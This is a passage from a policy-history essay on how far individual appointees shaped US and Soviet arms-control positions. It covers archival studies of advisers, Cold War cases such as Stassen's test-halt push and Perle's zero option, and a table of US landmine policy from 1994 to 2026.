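They also checked whether presidents had surrounded themselves with people like themselves. Differences between administrations accounted for only 4 to 18 percent of the variation in hawkishness, and the rest was among people serving the same president. This counts against the simplest version of the selection problem, in which hawkish presidents hire hawks and dovish presidents hire doves. It is also consistent with Malis's model, in which some leaders gain from appointing officials who disagree with them.

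However, the check covers only biographical facts. Two officials who served at the same time and share the same nine characteristics get essentially the same score. Reagan could have chosen from hundreds of Republicans with military service, and if he picked the one whose opinions matched his own, the scores would not reflect it. For the same reason, the study measures what kinds of people do in government but cannot distinguish one appointee from another with a similar career.

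Comparing meetings within one administration also assumes that the president's views did not change. Jimmy Carter, for example, took a harder line after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979. If a president changes his mind first and then listens more to hawks, the pattern would be the same as if hawks had persuaded him.

The finding that the president's own hawkishness made no difference is the weakest part of the study. It rests on only eight presidents, as the researchers acknowledge. Presidents could still have mattered, because every decision in the data had a president's approval. Krasner argued that a president shapes what officials dare to propose, and a hawkishness score based on party and war service would miss most of that influence.

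Even taken at face value, the study's estimates imply that one appointee makes a modest difference. The table compares whole teams at opposite extremes. Suppose a new adviser does a tenth of the talking and is more hawkish than his predecessor by the full gap between the most hawkish and most dovish teams. The team's average then moves a tenth of the way along the scale, and the expected number of conflictual decisions rises by about 12 percent. In an average meeting, the chance of at least one such decision would rise from roughly 23 percent to 25 percent, or to about 29 percent if the adviser did a quarter of the talking. These are rough calculations from the published estimates, but they suggest that replacing a whole team matters far more than replacing one member.

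### Which advisers get their way

An average across advisers can't show whether a few of them win most of the arguments. The same four researchers coded what advisers recommended in a random sample of the meetings and compared it with what happened. Their main results appear in SRH's *Advisory Influence in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (2023), a Florida International University notice of a talk on the work. Hawkish advisers had more influence than others, and so did advisers who put more effort into preparing before a meeting, but the two groups were different people. Experience and social connections gave no detectable advantage.

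The researchers think hawks win because other people, especially conservative leaders who admire the traits they associate with hawkishness, defer to them. If so, a dovish appointee may need to prepare more to achieve the same result. This would matter in weapons policy, where an official who wants a treaty often has to work out verification and definitions before anyone takes the idea seriously.

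This research is newer and less settled than the work on the meetings as a whole. Jost lists the paper, now called *How Hawks Win*, as under revision for the *American Political Science Review*, and it won a 2025 prize from the American Political Science Association's foreign policy section. Kertzer was still presenting the research with some caution in 2026. According to MIT SSP's *Advisers in Foreign Policy* (2026), which announced an April seminar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, hawkish advisers "appear to enjoy distinctive advantages in deliberations". By then the team had collected nearly 700,000 pages of minutes, transcripts and briefing papers.

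### What a department gives its head

In 2022 Schub published a test of the old claim that officials' positions follow from their jobs. He studied 61 occasions, from the Eisenhower to the Carter administration, when a president and his advisers considered using force. He extracted 5,404 statements by 176 people from 382 documents and sorted them by department. He measured whether officials talked about an adversary's politics or its military, how uncertain they sounded, and whether the State Department or the civilian side of the Pentagon wanted the more aggressive policy.

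He classified the subject matter of 475 passages by hand and used them to train a program, which matched his classifications 88 percent of the time. He measured uncertainty by counting words such as "possibility" and "unpredictable". He judged aggressiveness by reading the documents himself, because the same proposal can be the hawkish option in one crisis and the dovish option in another.

Departments differed in what they told the president. State Department officials were about 60 percent more likely than others to concentrate on politics. That gap shrank and was no longer statistically significant when Schub compared departments within the same crisis, but the contrast between State and the Pentagon remained large. When North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969, defense officials weighed airstrikes against mining harbors, while diplomats considered how the Soviet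 Union would react. Words expressing uncertainty made up 5.6 percent of the words State officials used, compared with 5.0 percent for other departments.

But the departments hardly differed overall in how aggressive their recommendations were. The Pentagon's civilians took the more aggressive line in 30 percent of cases and State did in 25 percent, while their positions were much the same in the rest. William Rogers, Nixon's secretary of state, opposed bombing Cambodia in 1969, while Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, approved it. Three years later, Laird opposed using B-52 bombers against industrial sites in Hanoi and Haiphong, and Rogers consented.

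A sample of 61 cases could have been too small to show a moderate difference between the departments. The study of the president's meetings gives some reason to think one exists, because each additional speaker from the Defense Department was associated with about 14 percent more conflictual decisions, even after allowing for the advisers' hawkishness. But this may be partly because presidents invite more defense officials when they are already considering force.

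Schub's results suggest that a new secretary inherits the department's information more than its opinions. That information may be decisive on a new weapon, because the secretary often has no earlier view. *Bureaucracy and Cyber Coercion* (Demarest, Jost and Schub 2024) provides the best evidence on this for an emerging technology. It reports a survey experiment inside US Cyber Command, which runs military operations in computer networks. Earlier scholars had often compared how well cyber and conventional weapons could coerce an adversary by looking at their technical features, but the staff rated the two about equally, both for coercion and for battlefield effects.

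The researchers then gave the same questions to members of the public. Cyber Command's staff were more optimistic than the public about coercion with every kind of weapon, which Demarest and colleagues attribute to the organization's culture rather than its budget interests or technical knowledge. They conclude that estimates can depend more on who assesses a technology than on which technology is assessed. An appointee who cannot change an organization's culture may therefore still change a position by choosing which organization does the assessment. However, the experiment measured beliefs in only one command and did not track whether they affected policy.

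### Whether groups cancel out individual biases

Some scholars of international relations doubt that individual psychology can explain what governments do, because groups make most decisions and discussion might correct each member's errors. Joshua Kertzer, Marcus Holmes, Brad LeVeck and Carly Wayne tested this in 2022 with three large group experiments on biases that tend to make people more hawkish. These biases lead people to value an offer less when an adversary makes it, assume that an adversary's harmful act was deliberate, and take larger gambles when facing a loss.

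Groups showed these biases about as strongly as individuals did. It made little difference whether a leader decided for the group or the members decided together, and diverse groups did no better than homogeneous ones, although they were slightly more prone to disagreement. The experiments weaken the objection that discussion cancels out individual psychology. But they also give little support to the idea that a particular appointee matters, because if nearly everyone has a bias, the group will have it whoever is appointed. The case that individual appointees matter depends on traits that differ between people, as hawkishness does in the archival study.

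### How far the findings carry over to weapons technology

The studies of the president's meetings and of crises cover decisions that reached the president. Most positions on weapons technology never reach him, or reach him only as a short paper for approval. Jost and colleagues expect advisers to matter more, and presidents less, on issues of lower salience. Schub thinks departmental interests may count for more outside crises, because the leader pays less attention and the budgetary rewards are clearer. Both could be right, in which case officials below the president would have a great deal of influence over a Pentagon directive on a new weapon but might use it to argue for their department.

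The records also miss some of the ways officials exert influence. *The Role of Advisors*, a 2025 chapter by Jost, Kertzer and colleagues, lists control of the agenda and political pressure alongside advice. An official who keeps a proposal from reaching the president leaves no trace in the minutes of the president's meetings. This may be the easiest way to win on obscure technical questions, since nobody outside the departments is likely to ask what happened to the proposal.

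Hawkishness is a poor guide to many of these questions. A hawk may support regulation to stop companies from selling AI chips to a rival but oppose a treaty restricting autonomous weapons. Two hawks may disagree about whether a new weapon works. An official's decade of birth and combat record are also weak predictors of his opinion of encryption. An appointee's past statements about a technology are a better guide to what he will do about it. The archival method might still work if researchers could score officials on such statements, but there may be very few about a new technology.

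The studies of advisers also stop at the decision. They do not record whether it survived the departure of the adviser who urged it, or cover the clearances that follow, such as the 160 workdays on the Pentagon's official timetable for a directive. Their findings should therefore apply best where a president can act quickly and alone, as with a voting instruction at the UN or a presidential memorandum. They should apply less well to regulations and directives, which many offices have to clear, and least well to treaties, where the Senate matters too.

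The findings may also apply less well today because the sample comes from the Cold War. Jost and colleagues got generally consistent results when they excluded decisions about the Soviet Union, and researchers have used the same measure of hawkishness since 1991. That is some reassurance about the subject matter, but the advisory system has changed as well. Jost and colleagues say their argument requires a leader who is open to advice, and advisers who have access to the leader and can disagree without fear of retribution. They had authoritarian governments in mind as the exceptions, but a White House that dismisses career staff on suspicion of disloyalty also meets these conditions less well than most of the administrations in their data did. Clark and colleagues similarly argue that officials' influence depends on how centralized decisions are and on what leaders look for when they choose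 officials. If loyalty now counts for more, advisers probably differ less than they did between 1947 and 1988, and an appointee's opinions are more likely to match the president's.

The evidence on heads of government is the least applicable to appointees. A secretary of defense has less power than a president, and Jones and Olken found no effect on growth even from the death of a democratic president or prime minister. Growth is a very demanding test, though, since a single official may well be able to change a clause in a directive without measurably affecting the economy. Fuhrmann and Horowitz studied a weapons decision, but starting a nuclear program is so large and expensive that a leader has to be involved, while an official needs much less support to rewrite the definition of an autonomous weapon.

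## Nuclear and biological arms control in the Cold War archives

Declassified memos carry names and dates, so historians can often use them to distinguish between two advisers with similar careers, which a hawkishness score cannot do. Governments have released enough Cold War papers for historians to say, for some weapons decisions, who first proposed a change, who resisted it and what information the leader had when he chose. Six disputes, five American and one Soviet, are good tests of individual influence because each made one or two people famous for a new position. The records are fullest for the 1950s and for 1969. For the 1980s, historians still rely heavily on memoirs and on what participants told journalists at the time.

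### Harold Stassen and the nuclear test halt

In March 1955 Dwight Eisenhower made Harold Stassen, a former governor of Minnesota, his special assistant for disarmament, and Stassen was soon nicknamed the "secretary of peace" in Washington. In a 1977 interview with Thomas Soapes, *Mr. Harold Stassen*, Stassen recalled that the departments had been deadlocked and that his first instruction was to develop a policy. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles disliked the appointment, and the historian David Tal describes a quarrel over policy as well as rank in *The Secretary of State versus the Secretary of Peace* (2006). Stassen wanted to reach partial agreements with the Soviet Union through compromise, while Dulles took an "all or nothing" approach and valued disarmament proposals mainly as propaganda.

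In 1957 the United States would agree to stop testing nuclear weapons only as part of a package in which both sides also stopped producing fissile material (uranium and plutonium) for weapons. Eisenhower settled a new version of the package at a White House meeting on May 25. According to the State Department's *Memorandum From the Delegation to the Subcommittee*, his aide Robert Cutler wrote up the decisions, which the departments cleared and Eisenhower approved.

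Six days later, at disarmament talks in London, Stassen gave the chief Soviet delegate, Valerian Zorin, a long paper on how far the United States might move, titled *Informal Memorandum From the Chairman of the Delegation*. Stassen wrote that his delegation would favorably consider a ten-month halt to testing that began as soon as a treaty took effect, before any inspectors were in place. An international board could then extend the halt. In return, the Soviet Union would have to favorably consider ending production of fissile material for weapons. Stassen postponed the proposed date for that to about April 1959 because Moscow seemed unready for an earlier one. He also suggested that each side might cut its armed forces from 2.5 million men to 2.1 million and later to 1.7 million.

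Britain was still building its nuclear arsenal and had the most to lose from an early end to production. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan thought Stassen's action "singularly inept", and the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the episode quotes his protest to Eisenhower that nobody had warned London. Stassen had cabled Washington that no "paper of U.S. proposals" had gone to the Soviets (*Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom*, 1957). On June 4 Dulles replied that the memorandum "exceeded your authority both as to substance and procedure" (*Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, 1957). The next day he told Macmillan by telephone that Stassen had orders to get the paper back or make clear that it was unauthorized.

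Stassen insisted that he had stayed within his instructions. In his *Letter From the President's Special Assistant (Stassen) to the Secretary of State*, he said that he had consulted the other three Western delegations on every point and had handed over his talking paper only so that the Soviets would interpret it accurately. Dulles partly undercut his own charge about substance when he told Macmillan, in the same call, reproduced in a second *Editorial Note*, that the British defense minister had cleared the points Macmillan was complaining about. Stassen's clearest offense was therefore procedural, because he had given the Soviets a text they could use against America's allies.

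Stassen lost the argument in Washington over the following months. The Western powers kept the test halt tied to the rest of the package in their August proposals, and in September Dulles complained in his *Letter From the Secretary of State to the President* that Stassen wanted an agreement "on almost any terms". Stassen made a last attempt on January 6, 1958, when he proposed separating the test halt from the rest of the package. Testing would stop for 24 months, and each country would accept eight to twelve monitoring stations on its territory (National Security Council, 1958).

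The Joint Chiefs and the Pentagon opposed Stassen. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, which made the weapons, said that the physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence thought several score stations were necessary. Dulles said he might support the plan on technical and military grounds, but that retreating from the August position would look like weakness. He also wanted Congress to change the atomic energy law first, so that the United States could share weapons information with Britain. Otherwise, he expected the British to refuse to stop testing. Eisenhower agreed with Stassen about the weight of world opinion, but the closing pages of the minutes show that he kept the August proposals "for the time being" and ordered technical studies. Stassen resigned the next month.

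Yet on August 22, 1958, Eisenhower offered to suspend American nuclear tests for a year while negotiators worked out a ban with inspections, without waiting for an agreement on fissile material. Tal concludes that Dulles won the struggle with Stassen but that Stassen "had his way" on policy. The American program did change along the lines Stassen had urged, about six months after he left.

Most of the documents in between are about Dulles, however. In late March he suggested that Eisenhower announce a two-year halt in testing after that summer's tests. *Memorandum of Conversation with the President*, his own note of the meeting, attributes the suggestion to an intelligence estimate that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, might announce a halt within two or three days. Strauss, the deputy defense secretary Donald Quarles and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs objected, and Dulles dropped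 the idea. The Soviets then announced their halt. In April Dulles consulted four newly recruited disarmament advisers and told Eisenhower in a State Department memorandum that the political damage from testing appeared to outweigh its slight military gains. An aide's *Memorandum of Conversation Between President Eisenhower and Secretary of State Dulles* (1958) records that by July Eisenhower expected to have to take "a political decision soon".

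The best explanation that leaves Stassen out is that the Soviet halt to testing forced the change. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume III* largely gives this explanation, saying that once Moscow stopped, the United States had to choose between looking warlike and stopping too. Congress had removed the British obstacle by July. During July and August, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva to study how to detect tests. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from that August, Quarles argued that joining those talks had implicitly committed the United States to a suspension if the two sides could agree on inspection.

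It explains the timing of the change better than its content. In a December 1957 paper, which James Lay circulated in *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*, Stassen pointed out that on June 7, a week after he gave Zorin his memorandum, the Soviets had accepted inspection stations on their territory. So a separate, inspected halt was already a worked-out option when Dulles needed one. Stassen probably deserves credit for preparing that option but little for getting it adopted. The selection problem is mild here, since Eisenhower had hired him to end a deadlock and had not settled on a test halt himself. The change outlasted Stassen, Dulles and the administration. Neither superpower tested from November 1958 until the Soviets resumed in September 1961. The 1963 treaty allowed underground tests, which was closer to what Strauss's successor, John McCone, had wanted than to Stassen's plan.

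### Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons

On November 25, 1969, Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and confine its research to defense. This was a goal change, because the government had been making these weapons and planning for their use. Several people have a claim to credit for the decision.

In the earliest document, dated April 30, Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird asked Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, for an immediate review of chemical and biological weapons because he expected public criticism of them to grow. On May 7 Morton Halperin, who was then on Kissinger's staff and later wrote *Bureaucratic Politics* with Allison, sent Kissinger a draft reply and supported an early study. Kissinger agreed two days later, and the formal order for a study went out on May 28. *The Nixon Administration's Decision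 to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler 2001) reproduces most of this correspondence.

In the summer of 1969, Laird told his staff that the government should stop saying "CBW", for chemical and biological warfare, because the phrase lumped two separate programs together. The first point in the State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), which set out Nixon's decisions, is that officials will no longer use the term. Few archival traces of influence are this clear. The Pentagon's contribution to the study ran late, and the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* reproduces a note in which Laird reminded an assistant secretary that he had requested the study and expected his instructions to be followed. Laird pressed for the review that ended a Pentagon weapon, although bureaucratic politics would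 lead one to expect the head of the Pentagon to defend it.

By the autumn, many others agreed with Laird. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, wrote to Kissinger in October that a panel of scientists had already recommended renouncing biological weapons and destroying the stocks, and that he agreed. On November 17, the day before the NSC met, a State Department official advised the secretary of state to support Laird's position, which was to limit biological research to defense and guarding against technological surprise. By the time the council met, State and Defense agreed on almost everything.

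The best-known claim of individual influence concerns Matthew Meselson, a biologist who had been Kissinger's colleague at Harvard. Meselson wrote papers for Kissinger arguing that biological weapons were dangerous to keep and of little use to the United States. The Meselson Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* lists one from September 1969 on the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 treaty against using chemical and biological weapons. That November, Nixon decided to send the treaty to the Senate. The archive's companion page, *Nixon Decisions 1969-1970*, describes a close relationship between Meselson and Kissinger over decades. Their friendship gave Meselson access to the White House that no government post would have guaranteed.

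Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview with Meselson, credits him specifically with the decision on toxins, which are poisons that living organisms produce. Nixon had left them out of his announcement but renounced them in February 1970, a month after Meselson circulated a paper called "What Policy for Toxins?" The timing is consistent with Meselson's influence, but officials would have had to decide about toxins even without him. Michael Guhin of Kissinger's staff had set out the arguments for keeping and for ending the program in a memo on December 18, before Meselson's paper. Members of Congress had noticed the omission, and the *New York Times* had reported a dispute between agencies about it. Meselson may well have tipped the choice, but Statecraft credits him with more than that.

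Both decisions were easy because the military did not value the weapons highly. The interagency review found that they gave the United States no compelling military advantage. The arsenal's toxins included 23,000 cartridges of botulinum, but the Joint Chiefs thought only one toxin, which incapacitates but does not usually kill, was worth further research. If this explanation is right, any competent officials would have reached the same result once protests over Vietnam made the programs embarrassing. Nixon expected political credit for the decision, and the next day he had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Lyndon Johnson could not have achieved it.

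*Biological warfare*, a review essay in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that secret field trials had shown that biological weapons could kill on a huge scale. The claim that they were useless may therefore have been partly a message to poorer countries, which might otherwise have seen them as a cheap answer to the American nuclear arsenal. The claim could still have been true for the United States, since a weapon that acts slowly and unpredictably may be of little use to a state with thousands of nuclear warheads but very attractive to a state with none. This reading gives Meselson no role, because American planners had their own reason to call the weapons worthless.

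Nixon had not picked Laird, a longtime congressman, for his opinions on anthrax, so selection explains little. But the defense secretary, the science adviser, the State Department and Kissinger's staff all favored the same policy, so removing any one of them would probably not have changed the outcome. The strongest case for Laird's influence is that he affected the timing. The position has lasted better than any other covered here. The United States signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, ratified it in 1975 and is still a party. Practice did not match declared policy for a while, however. In 1975 a Senate committee learned that the Central Intelligence Agency had kept a small stock, including 100 grams of anthrax, in violation of Nixon's order.

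### Paul Nitze's walk in the woods

Unlike Stassen, who had described a position his president had approved, Paul Nitze offered a Soviet negotiator a deal of his own design in July 1982, without presidential approval. Nitze led the American delegation at the Geneva talks on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF), missiles that could strike targets across Europe but not across the Atlantic. The Soviet Union was deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads. NATO planned to respond by deploying 572 American missiles in Western Europe from late 1983. Of these, 108 were Pershing IIs, fast ballistic missiles that could reach Soviet territory in minutes, and 464 were slower cruise missiles.

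Nitze and his counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, went for a walk in the Jura mountains near Geneva, sat on a log, and worked through a package. Each side would have 75 launchers in Europe. Each SS-20 carried three warheads and each American launcher carried four single-warhead cruise missiles, so the Soviets would have 225 warheads and the Americans 300. The United States would give up the Pershing II, and the Soviet Union would freeze its SS-20s in Asia at 90. The two men agreed to present the package at home as a joint exploration, so that neither government would appear to have proposed it. *Deadly Gambits* (1984), by the journalist Strobe Talbott, reconstructs the episode, and Nitze gave his own account in his 1989 memoir, *From Hiroshima to Glasnost*.

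Both governments refused. In Washington, Eugene Rostow, the director of ACDA, supported Nitze, while Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, led the opposition. Ronald Reagan objected to giving up America's fast missiles while the Soviets kept theirs. Kvitsinsky returned to Geneva in September with the Soviet rejection. Rostow lost his job the following January, and Reagan replaced him with Kenneth Adelman.

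Moscow's refusal makes it hard to blame Perle for the failure, although Talbott's account gives him a large part in it. Soviet leaders hoped that protests in Western Europe would stop the American missiles without any Soviet concession, and they wanted British and French missiles to count in the balance. American officials feared that dropping the Pershing II would weaken West Germany's willingness to accept any missiles, though Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor at the time, later complained that nobody had asked him. For these reasons, any negotiator with any compromise would probably have failed in 1982. However, the two refusals may not have been independent, which would weaken this argument. If Moscow had learned that Washington was unenthusiastic, it had little reason to accept first.

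Nitze's case is the clearest example of absorption among the six. He was a hawk with four decades in government and held the lead post on the issue, yet he hardly moved the official position. In March 1983 Reagan did offer an interim agreement with equal numbers above zero, but he kept the Pershing II, and allied governments had been pressing him for some flexibility anyway. The episode also shows that an official's reputation can be a poor guide to what he will do in a post. Nitze had campaigned against Jimmy Carter's arms treaty with Moscow, yet he improvised a compromise with a Soviet diplomat.

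### Richard Perle's zero option

Reagan's opening position in Geneva, which Nitze had tried to soften, was largely Perle's work. Perle had spent the 1970s as an aide to Senator Henry Jackson, a leading critic of agreements with Moscow. Under Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, he ran the Pentagon's arms control policy and its campaign against technology exports. When the administration was deciding what to ask for in 1981, the State Department wanted to treat zero as an ideal and leave room to settle for equal, lower numbers. Perle would accept only zero, meaning that NATO would cancel all 572 missiles if the Soviets scrapped every SS-20 and the older missiles the SS-20 was replacing.

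Weinberger took the proposal to the NSC in October 1981. According to the declassified minutes, he expected the Soviets to reject it and thought the United States would gain either way. Reagan adopted the zero option and announced it in a speech on November 18. Many arms control experts thought Perle had chosen terms Moscow could never accept so that the United States would deploy its missiles. The Soviets refused, and walked out of the talks when the first American missiles arrived in late 1983.

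In February 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev stopped insisting that any agreement on intermediate-range missiles wait for limits on American missile defenses, and by July he had agreed to eliminate them worldwide. He and Reagan signed the INF Treaty that December. It banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 of them.

Two explanations compete with Perle's influence. The first is that the idea was not originally his. West German Social Democrats were already talking of a "zero solution" before he took it up, and Reagan, who disliked nuclear weapons more than most of his advisers did, was drawn to a proposal he could explain in a sentence and may have needed no persuading. The second, stronger explanation is that the American proposal had been on the table for over five years without result, and the change came from Gorbachev.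 Gorbachev, the Soviet economy and the American missiles already in Europe are enough to explain why there was a treaty at all in 1987.

Perle's contribution to the INF Treaty was to set the American opening position at zero missiles when the government had no settled position. Had the State Department's version prevailed in 1981, the two sides would more likely have bargained over how many missiles each could keep, as Nitze and Kvitsinsky did. Once Reagan had offered zero in public, he could not easily refuse it, and the offer committed people who would have preferred something else. When Nixon and Kissinger argued in 1987 that removing the missiles would leave Western Europe exposed, they were objecting to their own party's standing offer. The case also partly answers the selection problem, since Reagan's senior appointees disagreed and he had to choose between them. The position survived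 Perle's departure from the Pentagon in 1987 and four later presidents. It ended in 2019, when Trump withdrew from the treaty after years of American complaints that Russia was violating it.

### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty reread

In March 1983 Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research program on defenses against nuclear missiles, some of them in space. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty was an obstacle because Article V banned developing, testing or deploying space-based missile defenses. U.S. administrations had interpreted that ban as covering lasers and other new technologies as well as rockets.

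Abraham Sofaer, a former federal judge who became the State Department's legal adviser in 1985, concluded that year that they need not. His argument ran roughly as follows:

1. The treaty defines an ABM system as one "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars.
2. Article V bans only things that meet this definition, so it does not reach a laser.
3. A separate statement attached to the treaty deals with systems "based on other physical principles", and requires the two sides to discuss limits on them before anyone deploys one.
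4. The United States could therefore develop and test lasers in space, though not deploy them.

Critics replied that the word "currently" shows the list is illustrative, so the definition also covers later inventions. They read the attached statement as covering only new kinds of fixed, land-based defenses, the type the treaty allowed in small numbers. Nixon's officials had also told the Senate in 1972 that the ban covered space-based lasers. Gerard Smith, who had negotiated the treaty, rejected the new reading, as did Raymond Garthoff, a member of his delegation, in *Policy versus the Law* (1987).

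Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, announced the new reading of the ABM Treaty on television in October 1985. Allies and members of Congress protested, and within days the administration compromised by calling the broad reading legally justified but running SDI under the old one. Sam Nunn, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, reviewed the ratification record and the classified negotiating record, and in March 1987 he told the Senate that they did not support Sofaer's reading. That year Congress withheld money for tests that would break the traditional reading. In 1988 the Senate attached a condition to the INF Treaty barring presidents from later adopting an interpretation different from the one the Senate had understood when it consented. The Clinton administration formally returned to the old reading of the ABM Treaty in July 1993.

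Sofaer was probably replaceable as a source of the legal argument, but less so as a source of legitimacy. The wish to test in space came from Reagan, and Philip Kunsberg, a Pentagon lawyer, had reached the same conclusion as Sofaer for Perle's side of the department before Sofaer finished his review. If Sofaer had said no, Perle and Weinberger could still have cited Kunsberg's opinion, but it would have lacked the authority of the State Department's own lawyer. Another legal adviser might well have refused, since several government lawyers who knew the treaty disagreed with Sofaer.

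His reading outlasted both his departure in 1990 and Reagan's presidency, but the United States never conducted a test under it. The case shows a weakness in changing a position by reinterpretation. A few officials could change the government's legal view almost overnight because a legal opinion needed no vote, but the Senate had a stake in the treaty's meaning and controlled the money. In 2002 George W. Bush openly withdrew the United States from the ABM Treaty, which ended the dispute over its wording.

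### Soviet scientists under Gorbachev

Advisers also helped shape Gorbachev's decisions from 1985 to 1987. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista traced their influence in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), using Soviet records and interviews. The book's main figures include Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist and vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, and Roald Sagdeev, who ran the country's space research institute. Both had spent years meeting American scientists who favored arms control, and in 1983 they helped set up a committee of Soviet scientists to study the subject.

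They argued that the Soviet Union should not build its own version of SDI, because cheap countermeasures could defeat the American one. If so, Moscow could safely reduce its missiles without first getting SDI stopped, and that concession made the INF Treaty possible. They also argued that the Soviet Union could stop testing nuclear weapons and let foreigners check. Gorbachev began a unilateral halt in August 1985. The next summer, almost thirty years after Zorin had accepted inspection stations in principle, American seismologists set up instruments near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Velikhov's academy had arranged this with the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American group.

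Evangelista argues that the structure of the Soviet state determined how much such advisers could do. Outsiders had great difficulty getting a hearing, but a scientist who persuaded the general secretary could see an idea become policy very quickly, since no legislature and few rival agencies could block it. Advisers in Washington had many more ways to get a hearing, but turning an idea into policy after that took much longer. This is close to Byman and Pollack's point about concentrated power, with the addition that the leader has to be willing to listen.

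Velikhov's career also allows a rare comparison over time, because he held similar views and a senior post before Gorbachev came to power. Under Yuri Andropov, the scientists could point to little beyond a 1983 halt in anti-satellite weapons tests. From 1985, the same people achieved far more with much the same arguments. That suggests the change of leader was decisive. It also suggests the selection problem is acute in Gorbachev's case, because he promoted and consulted advisers who thought as he did.

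In a 2000 article, *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued against crediting individuals with the change in Soviet policy. The Soviet economy was stagnating while military spending took an enormous share of it. They reasoned that any leader would have come under pressure to retrench, and that new ideas prospered because they suited a country that had to cut back. This explains the direction of Soviet policy well, but its particulars less well. Economic decline did not require inviting American seismologists to Kazakhstan, and older officials facing the same figures had recommended other ways to cope, including a Soviet SDI program.

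The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in February 1987 because the United States had not joined its halt. Its acceptance of inspectors on Soviet soil lasted longer. The INF Treaty included such inspections, and Russia accepted them in later strategic arms treaties.

### What the files leave out

Archives are best at establishing the order of events. They can show that Dulles proposed a test halt before the Soviets announced theirs, or that Guhin wrote about toxins before Meselson did, which rules out some explanations. They also show the arguments people made to one another, which often differed from the ones they made in public. They are poor evidence of why a leader agreed. Neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentioned the biological weapons decision in his memoirs, and the minutes of a meeting seldom record what a president had decided before it began.

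The written record also depends on who wrote it, and parts of it are missing. Dulles wrote the account of the March 1958 meeting with Eisenhower and several of the telegrams that make Stassen look reckless. He warned Eisenhower that his summary of the April advisers' meeting perhaps gave "a greater impression of definiteness than was, in fact, the case". Without that warning, a historian would have read the summary as a firm consensus. The State Department's editors found no record of a telephone call between Dulles and Stassen in June 1957, and reviewers found a page missing from the council's copy of the January 1958 minutes. The 1969 interagency report on biological weapons exists in two releases with different passages blacked out.

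Editors then choose what to print. The State Department editors who compiled the volume on the mid-1950s said they had centered it on Eisenhower's opinions and decisions and included papers on the interagency process that Stassen ran. Readers of that volume will naturally find both men important. Stassen's office also kept files, which makes him much easier to find in the archives than an adviser who worked by telephone. The Eisenhower Library's *Office of Special Assistant for Disarmament* lists 200 numbered notes from his interdepartmental committee alone.

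The more serious bias is in which cases historians study. They write about officials who stood out because they won, as Perle did, or failed in an interesting way, as Nitze did, and rarely about an assistant secretary whose memo went unanswered. Six cases chosen because the individuals stood out therefore cannot show how often an appointee changes a position, only that some have done so and how. The study of presidents' meetings in the same period avoided this bias by counting everyone who spoke, but it gives much less detail about each of them.

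The bias also hides people inside the famous cases. At the August 1958 meeting on the test halt, Philip Farley of the State Department explained what the detection systems under discussion in Geneva could and could not do, and urged his superiors to act before Moscow could portray the American change as a response to pressure. The meeting ended with the draft policy going back to a drafting group, whose members the minutes do not name. In the Dulles-Stassen controversy that historians argue about, Farley and the drafters appear, if at all, as names on an attendance list.

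## Landmines, laser weapons and nuclear policy since 1991

Most of the memos that would show who proposed what in decisions since 1991 are still classified. But researchers can use public documents to follow a single question and see whether the position differs between officials, administrations and countries. If it changes when a new defense secretary arrives under the same president, the secretary is a plausible cause. If it changes only when the White House changes party, the president and his supporters are more likely causes. A position that stays the same under everyone is probably due to something they all faced, such as a military commitment abroad or the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty needs.

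Jervis's warning about before-and-after comparisons applies strongly here, because a new president replaces most senior officials at once.

### American landmine policy under five presidents

Landmines provide the longest series of policy documents. An antipersonnel mine explodes when someone steps on or touches it. Persistent mines stay dangerous for years, while non-persistent ones have a timer that blows them up and a battery that eventually dies. The Ottawa Treaty of 1997 bans both kinds but not mines meant for vehicles. The United States has never joined, and its declared policy has changed often. The Stimson Center's *Biden's Disturbing Legacy on Landmines* counted seven policy documents between 1996 and 2024.

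| Date | President and officials | Rule on antipersonnel mines | Ottawa Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Bill Clinton; William Perry, defense secretary | Eventual elimination as a goal; Congress had barred exports in 1992 | Not yet written |
| 1997 | Clinton; William Cohen, defense secretary; John Shalikashvili, chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Persistent mines only in Korea; self-destructing mines to go by 2003, or 2006 in Korea | Declined to sign; then aimed to join in 2006 |
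| 2004 | George W. Bush; Donald Rumsfeld, defense secretary; Lincoln Bloomfield, State Department | Self-destructing mines anywhere; no persistent mines after 2010 | Refused to join |
| 2014 | Barack Obama; Chuck Hagel, defense secretary | No use outside Korea; no production or purchase | Hoped to join, with no date |
| 2020 | Donald Trump; Mark Esper, defense secretary | Self-destructing mines anywhere, if a regional commander approves | No stated aim of joining |
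| 2022 | Joe Biden; Lloyd Austin, defense secretary; Stan Brown, State Department | No use outside Korea; no production, purchase or transfer | Hoped to join, with no date |
| 2024 | Biden; Austin | Same rule, with an exception for Ukraine | Same |
| 2025–26 | Trump; Pete Hegseth, secretary of war | Self-destructing mines anywhere, as an interim rule during a review | No stated aim of joining |

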